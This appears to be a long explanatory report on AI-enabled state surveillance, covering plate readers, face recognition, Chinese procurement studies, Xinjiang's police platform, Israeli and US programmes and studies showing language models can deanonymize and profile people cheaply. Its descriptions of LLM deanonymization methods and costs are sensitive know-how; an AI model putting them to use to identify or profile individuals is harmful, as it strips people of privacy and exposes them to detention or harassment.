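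A Flock representative replied that the software had worked correctly and would have reported a match even if the middle digits had been full size. Police want alerts on partial plates, the representative said, because a partial number is sometimes all they have at first. The company trains officers to compare the whole plate before acting. Alerting on partial matches is sensible for a hit-and-run in which the witness remembers half a number, but much less so for stolen plates, because the owner can usually supply the full number.

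Police can also use Flock's cameras to look for people. They have done so at least hundreds of times, with searches such as "person on skateboard", according to data reviewed by the news outlet 404 Media, which Schneier quotes. Some searches mentioned a person's race or signs of their politics. Other manufacturers offer similar features. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology is spending over $3 million on more than 500 cameras whose specifications suggest they can sort people by age, gender and clothing colour. The university says it keeps the data for up to 30 days, with exceptions.

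Clearview AI, an American face-search company, has copied tens of billions of pictures from websites and social media, so its searches in effect cover everyone with a public photograph online. An officer uploads a picture and receives similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. ICE signed a new contract with Clearview in 2025, citing investigations of child sexual exploitation and of assaults on officers. ICE agents also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares the face of a person in front of them with government photographs, including pictures from border crossings.

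In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Jason Koebler of 404 Media argues that the government uses contractors to sidestep warrant requirements. This fairly describes some purchases of location data but is less clearly true of plate readers, because American police have never generally needed a warrant to read a number plate on a public road. The harder legal question is whether months of such readings, taken together, are a search. The Supreme Court's decisions in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* strengthen the argument that they are, but both cases concerned phones.

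Sam Biddle, an Intercept reporter, says in the same discussion that opposition to Flock comes from across the political spectrum. The company has noticed the opposition, and its chief executive has since apologised for calling a group that maps Flock's cameras "terrorists".

### The trade in surveillance systems

Companies also sell these systems abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 1,636 deals in face-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021. They started with the sources of a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, then searched company websites and news coverage. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215, but together they accounted for only 28% of the total. China also exported the most "smart city" systems, which include urban camera networks, with 158 deals. Germany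 was second with 124.

Autocracies and weak democracies were the buyers in 44% of Chinese face recognition deals and 24% of American ones. Richer countries buy more technology and are more often democracies, so Beraja and colleagues compared face recognition with other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment. Relative to those products, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to import face recognition from China. American exports showed no such pattern. Chinese aid did not explain the difference. Neither did the decisions of IBM, Microsoft and Google to restrict their own sales, because the pattern existed before the first of those policies appeared in 2018.

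Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese face recognition in years of greater unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of importing it rose by between 7 and 10 percentage points. The researchers found no similar rise for mature democracies, for American face recognition or for other Chinese technology.

These results are suggestive, but the data behind them are rough. Companies choose which deals to announce, and a deal does not prove that anyone installed or used the system. The data also seem to define face recognition broadly, since one example is "digital intelligence" that helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets. The measure of unrest is even broader, counting 18 million events in news reports, including investigations, sanctions and expressions of disapproval. Because the purchases and the unrest fall in the same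 calendar year, the yearly figures cannot show which came first.

### Protest, police purchases and new software

Research inside China has much better data, because the government publishes its contracts and companies must register new software. Beraja and colleagues combined nearly three million government contracts with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They asked whether unrest led police to buy face recognition, whether the purchases reduced later unrest, and whether the companies that won the contracts became more innovative.

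To answer the first question, they compared each prefecture with itself over time. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, about 18 events, was followed by an increase of 0.20 standard deviations in police contracts for face recognition the next quarter. That is about 0.7 extra contracts, against an average of 1.7. Camera purchases also rose. Police forces that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

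Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore looked for unrest that arose largely by chance. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm may affect whether people in a particular city protest too, but there is no obvious other reason it would lead the police to buy software. Using only the unrest that such weather predicted, the researchers estimated a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. However, this method divides the data at random, and the median estimate across a hundred different divisions was 0.24. The effect is probably real, but closer in size to the simple estimate than to the larger one.

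The study found that weather that usually encourages protest had less effect on later unrest where police already had more face recognition software. A stock of software one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where police had bought cameras and software together, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as schools, hospitals and banks. This supports the view that the police software itself was responsible.

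The finding is still weaker than the one about purchases. Prefectures did not adopt face recognition at random, and police who bought it may also have recruited more informants or detained more organisers. The researchers ruled out some alternatives, including police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders, but they could not observe everything that police did. They also measured unrest through news reports, so protests could seem to decline in heavily watched places if those places also censor the news more. Censorship is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which are probably censored to different degrees.

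The companies benefited as well. Beraja and colleagues called a police contract "politically motivated" if it followed a quarter of above-average unrest. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half were for commercial customers. Companies that won no contracts did not seem to lose out.

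The estimate of ten additional products needs some qualification. The researchers infer the motive from timing, since stopping protests is not the stated purpose of any contract. Another program sorted the software into commercial and government products, and it was right only 72% of the time. The researchers also compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in equally restless places. Police contracts led to almost ten additional products in the basic comparison, but only four after adjusting for the size of the company and the contract, which was not statistically significant. The researchers object that this adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure, because police demand helps companies partly through large contracts. That objection is reasonable, but it also means that some of the benefit may come simply from the money.

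They also found that companies that won these contracts became about 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Few companies exported, so a handful of large ones could account for much of the increase.

### Police footage as training data

Police can give a company access to a very large number of faces, which other customers cannot. A company that analyses street video for the police may be able to train its software on that video, then use the improved software in a product that tracks shoppers in a store. One Chinese founder said in 2019, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

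Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested this by comparing companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many cameras per person with those whose first came from a prefecture with few. Both groups had police contracts, so the comparison controls for much of the benefit a contract brings through money, reputation and political connections. Over three years, companies with contracts from camera-rich prefectures released about 1.9 more commercial products, an increase of 20% on their earlier output, and 2.9 more government products, an increase of 52%. The two groups had been developing at similar rates before the contracts.

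The main weakness is that the researchers never saw what data any company received and inferred it from the number of cameras nearby. Companies in the camera-rich group were also older and had more capital, although adjusting for this changed the results little. Commercial output rose by about 5.8 products even among companies whose contracts came from places with few cameras. If the estimates are right, richer data accounts for roughly a quarter of the rise among the companies that had it, and the contract itself, or something that came with it, seems to matter more.

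Developers can also get training data from sources other than government footage. According to Sania and colleagues, the developers of Sfera, the Moscow metro's face-payment system, trained it partly on data from an app for exposing people's identities online.

### Which AI gets built

The Chinese studies make a good case that police demand caused companies to build more face recognition than they otherwise would have, and that some of it reached shops and foreign governments. This is close to path dependence in Pierson's sense, because unrest leads to purchases, purchases improve the product, and a better product is easier to sell to the next police force. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. They studied only the face recognition industry, so they could not tell whether its engineers would otherwise have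 built something more useful.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Developers train them mostly on text, which is plentiful on the internet, so footage from street cameras gives developers no comparable advantage. An intelligence agency's intercepted messages might, but none of these studies examined anything similar. The leading AI companies also have a huge number of private customers, which should make them less dependent on any one police force than a Chinese face-recognition start-up was. In some products, police may instead benefit from advances they neither requested nor paid for. For example, searching camera footage for a "person on skateboard" requires software that connects words with pictures, which developers can build from captioned images on the web.

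Democracies are another gap in the evidence. Beraja and colleagues mention American military research, Israel's technology sector and French nuclear power as cases where a democratic state's demand drove innovation, but did not test these cases. The finding that mature democracies don't buy more Chinese face recognition during unrest is only mildly reassuring, since a democracy can buy from its own companies. Flock's growth shows that police demand can support a very large surveillance business in a democracy. Nobody appears to have measured whether American cities buy more cameras after protests, or whether access to police data makes an American company's other products better. Many American cities publish their contracts, so researchers could start with the first question.

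## What language models add to the analysis of stored data

Intelligence agencies have long stored far more data than their staff could read. After the Snowden disclosures, the NSA struggled to tell Congress what its mass collection had achieved. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that it could point only to a single donation of $8,500 to al-Shabab, a Somali armed group. Ball's explanation is that the NSA was collecting data faster than it could analyse it, which is plausible, although officials have since described better results from Section 702. Language models ease this limit on analysis because they can do work that used to require a person who understood the text.

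### Joining records and reading text

Older platforms match records that share an identifier. ICE has used one called FALCON-SA, made by the software company Palantir, to link government and commercial databases. If a phone number in an immigration file also appears in a money-transfer record next to an unfamiliar name, the software puts the two records side by side, and an analyst learns of a connection that neither database showed alone. The analyst can easily check the match by looking at the number.

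Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that analysts using the earlier tools had to sort information into categories, such as names and telephone numbers, before they could analyze it. These tools are of little use for an interview transcript or a long chat until somebody reads it and sorts its contents into those categories.

A language model can fill in database fields from free text. Given a witness statement, it can list who was present, whose car they took and on what day, and an older platform can then match those facts with other records. It can also infer facts the writer never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who complains online about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". Drivers make this manoeuvre mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer lived there.

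Models can also link accounts that share no name or email address, because the same career, hobbies and complaints appear in both. They let an analyst start with a question instead of a person. In an example from Just Security, an official asks who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views, or who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. The model has to assess everyone in the dataset to answer. Its answer is much harder to check than a matching phone number, because people disagree about what an "unAmerican" view is.

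### From guessing traits to finding names

Staab and colleagues tested how well language models could infer personal traits from 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded eight traits, including age, income and place of birth, wherever they could work them out. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes place names and other identifying words, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

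These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who may have been wrong. The researchers also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and dropped the labels they were unsure of. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a general-purpose model could profile people without special training.

Putting a name to an anonymized record is harder, but a language model can sometimes do it. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed published work. A model with web search reported very high confidence in seven matches between these interviews and particular publications. Li checked them and rejected one, leaving six. Each attempt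 took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows down who the interviewee might be, but some of the matches were dissertations, which have one author.

Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills, so being named could embarrass them. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

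Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran larger tests in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Most of their tests used people who had openly linked their accounts on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers. They removed the names and links before testing. In other tests, they split a Reddit user's posts into two sets and tried to match them. The model could decline to guess.

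| What the model had to match | People sought | Found | Named guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users to real names, using web search | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Anthropic's interviews to scientists, using web search | 33 | 27% | 82%, in the researchers' judgement |
| LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users' older posts to their newer ones | 5,000 | about a third | 99% |
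| Reddit users' posts in one film forum to their posts in others | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |

The share of people identified varies so much because some reveal far more about themselves than others. People who link a forum account to a professional profile aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are easier to find than most. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same in harder cases, because a well-calibrated model would decline to guess more often. That is reasonable, but they could not test it on people who were trying to stay anonymous.

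The newest test gives grounds for both alarm and caution. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified themselves in "ask me anything" posts on Reddit, then tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could name them. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. When the researchers used a smaller model on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since nobody has a list of the real participants' identities to check against. But most people have less public information about them than the Reddit users did.

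The people in a dataset can also become easier to identify long after its release. In 2006 the internet company AOL published users' search histories without their names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave a model with web access 40 of these histories, chosen because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The researchers confirmed ten identities. Identifying a user also links that person to any searches in their history about illness, debt or divorce.

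### The cost of reading a million messages

Suppose an agency wants a short note on each of a million messages. Staab and colleagues took about 112 hours to label their 5,814 comments, or 52 an hour. Assume that the agency's analysts work at that speed and cost $50 an hour, including overheads. Models process text as fragments of words called tokens. Assume that the model reads 100 tokens per message, including a share of the instructions, and writes 20 per note. Prices vary between models and change often, so assume $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for a capable model in late 2026.

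| | Human analysts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 19,264 hours | 100 million tokens read, 20 million written |
| Total cost | about $963,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost per message | 96 cents | 0.1 cents |

The comparison may overstate the cost of the analysts, who could skim. At ten seconds a message, they would need 2,778 hours and cost about $139,000. It may also understate the cost of the model, because many models reason at length before they answer. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens about each message, its cost would rise to $25,500. With both changes, the model would still cost about a fifth as much as the analysts.

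These figures exclude the cost of secure computers, translation and, above all, checking the model's results. If the model picked out 1% of the messages and analysts reviewed those at the original speed, the review would cost about $9,600, nearly ten times as much as having the model read all the messages. An agency that wants to save money will therefore be tempted to cut the checking.

Investigating a person costs more than reading a message. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each profile in their web-search tests. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with little more than a person's name and employer or university, and built each profile in under ten minutes for less than $3, with over 90% accuracy. At $1 to $4 each, investigating 300 million people would cost between $300 million and $1.2 billion. A large government could afford that, but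 scanning everyone's messages first and investigating only the people the scan flagged would cost much less.

### Three million false alarms

Scanning everyone produces false alarms, which better technology reduces but does not remove. Suppose a population of 300 million includes 3,000 real targets, such as people planning attacks. A model that flags 99% of the targets and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else would flag 2,970 targets and about 3 million other people.

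| | Real targets | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 299,997,000 |
| Flagged | 2,970 | 2,999,970 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 296,997,030 |

The model flags about three million innocent people, and only one flagged person in 1,011 is a target. The general formula, where p is the share of targets in the population, s the share of targets flagged and f the share of everyone else flagged, is:

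share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, f matters far more than s. In this example, for about half the flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 100,000. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.999% accurate.

The same arithmetic applies to one of the bolder claims by Lermen and colleagues. They estimated that their method would find at least 9% of the people who could be found, with 90% of its guesses right, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That would require no more than about one false match per million people without a match. The researchers tested about 5,000 such people, far too few to measure a rate that low. If the false-match rate were actually one in 10,000, only about 8% of the guesses would be right.

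An agency could still use a poor flag as a first filter. The flag in the example reduces the number of people to examine by 99% and misses only 30 targets. A second test of the same quality would leave about 30,000 innocent people and 2,940 targets, and a third would leave 300 and 2,911. This works only if the tests make unrelated mistakes, and two models given the same sarcastic message may well misinterpret it in the same way. A second test that used different evidence would avoid that problem, but the agency would have to collect more data on three million people, nearly all of them innocent.

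The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If an analyst glances at a file and closes it, the person loses some privacy. Just Security lists worse outcomes, including a refused immigration application, a place on a watchlist and a visit from the police.

### Are models too often confidently wrong?

An agency cannot tell which of a model's answers to trust if the model cannot identify its own guesses. Just Security cites OpenAI's warning that a 2023 model could be "confidently wrong in its predictions", and a study in which five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%.

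With the best recent models, stated confidence is a better guide to which names are right. Wen and Li asked each model to state its confidence in every name it proposed. For six of the combinations they tried, 18% to 45% of all the proposed names were right, but 89% to 97% of those given with high or very high confidence were right. An agency could keep only the high-confidence names and have a fairly reliable list.

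But it would have to test every model separately. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it expressed very high confidence, but only 44% of the time when it expressed high confidence. DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right in 99% of its most confident answers with web search and 55% without it. Wrong answers also tend to name real people. When the right person had appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

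Staff are supposed to catch a model's mistakes, but they may trust it too much. An analyst also has reason to fear being blamed for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. So the risk of mistakes is a good reason not to act on a model's answer alone, but it gives us little reason to expect that agencies won't use models.

### Does access to data matter more?

Another view is that power comes from having the data, and that clever analysis adds little. Ko and colleagues tested this with film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names. They copied a few ratings from one of 1,000 customers' records, altered some of the scores and dates, and asked a model to find the original record. They compared the models with an older matching method that experts had designed for this dataset.

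| Ratings available | Older method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98–99% | 99% | 97% |
| 4 | 91–92% | 95% | 97% |
| 2 | 56–60% | 79% | 53% |

With eight ratings, the choice of method hardly mattered. With two, GPT-5 did much better than the older method, but Claude 4.5 did no better. Using a language model therefore doesn't automatically improve the analysis of tidy records like these.

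The other experiments also show how much identification depends on access to data. In the film-forum test by Lermen and colleagues, set to tolerate one wrong guess in ten, the model matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Wen and Li found that when the right person's name appeared in a search result, models identified that person 91% of the time, but even the best combination brought up the right name in only 53% of interviews. Without searching, some models named between 15% and 28% of the subjects from what they had learned in training, which is also a form of access to data.

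Earlier techniques could do little with ordinary prose. When Lermen and colleagues adapted an older method, designed for ratings, to match LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts, it found 0.1% of people, while the language model found 45% at the same standard of accuracy. The older method was a weak baseline, but no strong one existed. Whether stored text is useful therefore depends largely on the ability to analyze it.

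AI thus seems to make existing data much more valuable. Agencies could probably get better results than the researchers, who relied mostly on public posts and web searches, because an agency may also have private messages, location records and tax files. No one has published a comparable test on such data.

### What intelligence agencies have confirmed

American officials talk about AI more openly than they used to, but they seldom discuss particular uses. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he expects AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. These would draft key judgements, edit text and flag trends for people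 to review, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis said the tools would not do analysts' thinking for them.

The NSA has described similar aims. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to make tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, has said that it wants "access to all models", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. He added that AI would support analysts without replacing them. ExecutiveGov quotes him as saying that whenever the agency uses the models' output, a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" that it is complying with the law. That promise is sensible and easy to keep for a single report, but it would be much harder to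 keep if the models flagged three million items.

These statements don't confirm that any American agency runs a language model over the messages it collects under Section 702. Doing so could sidestep rules written for searches typed by people. In a request for government records, the ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties group, wrote that the NSA and other agencies "may" use AI to choose surveillance targets and process intercepted calls. Privacy International concludes from leaks, purchasing notices and officials' public remarks that intelligence agencies' AI can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. The inference is reasonable, since agencies have the data and the tools, and have said they want to sift more of the data. But outsiders know almost nothing about how often agencies do this or how many mistakes they make.

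+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, found that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was building its own language model. Three security sources confirmed the project, and an intelligence officer who said he led it had described it in a public lecture. The reporters could not establish whether the army had begun using the model.

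According to the sources, the army already used smaller language models to transcribe and translate calls, and to identify Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or used words that suggested "troublemaking". Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the results and choose people to arrest. Several sources said that a vague suspicion was often enough for detention without trial, and one said that a commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month. Because the army does not have to prove that the people it detains have done anything, false alarms do little to discourage it from using a model. The army declined to answer specific questions, but said that professionals lead a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible.

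The large model also shows how surveillance can supply training data for language models, as police cameras may have done for face recognition. Commercial models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, which people seldom write online. Unit 8200 had millions of recorded conversations, and one source said that the unit had trained the model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Another source said that calls such as one telling someone to come outside because the caller was waiting by the school were useless as intelligence but "gold" for training.

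## Which groups are watched most closely

A government can collect more data on one group than on others, or it can collect data on everybody and use it mainly against one group. China has done both in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people of about 11 million.

### Xinjiang's police platform

In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract to build a program that would predict terrorism from records of people's daily lives. This became the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes its sources, which included street cameras, checkpoints, visitor logs at housing estates, parcel deliveries, electricity meters, and devices that picked up the identifying codes of nearby phones. Drivers had to swipe an identity card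 to buy petrol. Officials also visited homes and typed what they learned into a mobile app, including each person's blood type and height. The platform filed all of this under the person's national identity number.

The authorities also took DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. A leaked police database from Ürümqi, the regional capital, contained millions of text messages and call records. The Intercept (2021) found evidence in the database that a public health-check programme passed biometric data to the police.

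The platform searched these records for departures from routine. It alerted officials when somebody used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad too long, or bought petrol for a car registered to another person. It could also alert them when somebody's relative had just got a new phone number. Officials had to check phones for 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. They also recorded who avoided the front door and who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

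Most of these criteria don't mention ethnicity or religion, but they fell hardest on Uyghurs and other Muslims, partly because guards and officials applied them unequally. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student from a Muslim minority, scanned her identity card at a shopping-centre checkpoint in 2019 and set off an alarm. She had forgotten her usual precaution of claiming she had left her card at home and acting like a wealthy student from the Han majority who couldn't be bothered with security.

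### From an alert to a camp

The app sent each alert to a local official, with questions to ask and a menu of answers. For unusual electricity use, the answers included building work, new appliances and "no explanation". The official then decided whether the police should investigate further. For people whom the system picked out at checkpoints, the app listed three possible actions: collect more information, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately.

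In 2019 ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published secret Chinese documents that included the results for one week in June 2017. The Irish Times' *China Cables* breaks the figures down further and reports that they covered only four areas of southern Xinjiang.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Formally arrested | 706 | 3% |
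| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for in these figures | 419 | 2% |
| Total flagged | 24,412 | |

Officials detained 87% of the people they were able to detain, so their review cleared few of them.

A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture gives reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch (2020) found that officials had detained one woman over four phone calls from abroad, and a man partly because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. About 10% of the detainees were detained for "terrorism" or "extremism". Officials did not accuse any of them of violence, and about four in five were on the list because of something a relative or associate had done.

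An official who worked with the platform said local arrest quotas led his colleagues to detain people at random, including drunkards and people they considered lazy. Later, tired and resentful, they asked leading questions and cleared people without checking. Human review failed in both periods, first because officials had a target and then because they had more alerts than they could handle.

### How the evidence came out

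Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. Because they had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, they could see what officials had to ask and record, but not how the central system chose names. James Mulvenon, a specialist in classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the platform substituted AI for human judgement. Other investigators found simple rules, and the quotas suggest that officials wanted large numbers of detainees whatever the software produced.

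China's embassy in London called the ICIJ documents "pure fabrication", but Mulvenon judged them authentic. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the Aksu list. When researchers rang a foreign number on the list, the sister of the woman detained over the phone calls answered. *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) analyses another leaked file, which gives the reasons for interning 311 people. Any one of these sources could be wrong, but it is very unlikely that they are all wrong in the same way.

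The Chinese government says it was fighting terrorism. Riots in Ürümqi killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several cities from 2013. The embassy said in 2019 that there had been no terrorist incident for three years. Outsiders cannot check this claim. Even if it is true, the data may still not have identified anyone dangerous, because credible estimates suggest that China interned up to a million people, and detention on that scale might reduce violence by itself.

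Detainees have had almost no redress. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) found no independent body they could appeal to and knew of no official the government had punished. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* (2026) estimates that several hundred thousand Uyghurs remain in prison. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) found that police in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong were buying AI-enabled biometric equipment, mostly through Chinese distributors that sanctions on named manufacturers do not cover.

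### Migrants and visa holders in the United States

Foreigners who want to enter the United States must give the government information that it could not demand from citizens. Since 2019 most visa applicants have had to list their social-media accounts, a rule the State Department expected to affect about 15 million people a year. In June 2025 the department told student-visa applicants to make their accounts public. It argues that every visa decision is a national-security decision and that nobody has a right to a visa.

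Officials also search the posts of people already in the country, in a programme known as "catch and revoke". At a 2025 trial, an immigration official testified that his analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names, most from an anonymous website that lists critics of Israel, and written reports on 100 to 200 people. Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written a student newspaper article about Gaza, spent more than six weeks in detention before a judge released her. That September, the trial judge ruled that the government had violated the free-speech rights of foreigners lawfully in the country. His reasoning does little to help applicants abroad, who may never learn why an official refused them a visa.

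ICE has tools for finding people as well as judging them. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) describes ELITE, a Palantir app that maps possible deportation targets and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address. If the score is misleading, agents may go to the wrong home. Epstein takes his description of the app from 404 Media, and he works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, which is campaigning for a state privacy law.

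Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that immigration agents had used the face-recognition app Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times. According to a government document obtained by 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. In one case the app returned two different names for the same woman. The Department of Homeland Security calls the app a lawful tool for accurately verifying identity and immigration status, but does not appear to have published an error rate.

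### Protesters

Protesters gather in public and often post pictures of themselves, so the police can identify them easily. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that six agencies had used face recognition on images from the unrest and protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. The agencies said they were looking for people suspected of crimes. Some people committed serious crimes during those weeks, and a photograph may have been the only lead.

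Officials may come to treat attendance at a protest as grounds for suspicion. Epstein argues that commercial location data makes it easy to track people at protests and those who peacefully observe ICE agents. Sania and colleagues cite Moscow residents who had joined earlier protests and said that police arrested them before major holidays, when no new protest had yet taken place.

### Palestinians in the West Bank

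Israel governs Palestinians in the West Bank under military law, while Israeli settlers there live under civil law. Surveillance follows the same division. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes Red Wolf, a facial recognition system at checkpoints in Hebron whose database contains only Palestinians. If the system doesn't recognise someone, a soldier can enrol them on the spot without their consent. Settlers in Hebron do not have to use these checkpoints.

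Soldiers have also used a phone app called Blue Wolf. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that they photographed Palestinians, including children and old people, to build the app's database, and that units competed for prizes by taking the most pictures. The app showed a colour indicating whether to detain the person or let them pass. The army's electronic intelligence unit also stored millions of phone calls made by Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud, until the company withdrew some services.

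The army said it carries out necessary security operations and tries to limit the harm to Palestinians' daily lives. Israel faces armed attacks from the West Bank, and identifying a wanted man at a checkpoint might prevent one. But the accounts of these systems come mainly from former soldiers and residents, and the army has published no figures for attacks prevented or people wrongly stopped. There also appears to be no public procedure for a Palestinian to correct an entry in these systems.

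### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People who claim benefits have to tell the state a great deal about their families, and a mistake on a form can look like fraud. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the program gave no reasons for the scores.

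The authority often demanded that parents repay the whole benefit over a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes, and courts placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care. The authority used software to help choose which families to investigate, but the repayment rule, which the courts upheld until 2019, probably did more damage.

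Redress has been slow but substantial. The government resigned in January 2021, and the data-protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. By 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Amsterdam caught a similar fault much sooner in its abandoned fraud program, SlimmeCheck, which was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch.

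### Unequal errors in face recognition

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition programs on about 18 million photographs. False matches, in which a program mistakes two different people for the same person, were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The gap varied greatly between programs. Some developed in Asia showed no gap for Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs was partly responsible.

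Facial recognition programs have improved since, but police do not always use the best ones. In December 2025 the UK government published tests of the program that British police used for searching their national database of custody photographs. The testers searched for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. At one low threshold, the program produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women). The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in testing.

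Police chiefs already knew about the bias. The Guardian reported that they raised the match threshold in 2024 to reduce it, then lowered it again after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. In effect, police chiefs accepted more false matches, mostly of Black and Asian people, in order to get more leads.

London's live face-recognition vans seem to do much better. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Eight of the ten involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure the bias precisely, but at that error rate the vans wrongly flag few people of any race.

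### Wrongful arrests

A false facial recognition match does the most harm when police treat it as proof. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That is a minimum, because police often don't disclose that they used it, and innocent people who plead guilty to get out of jail aren't counted. Most of the early known cases involved Black people.

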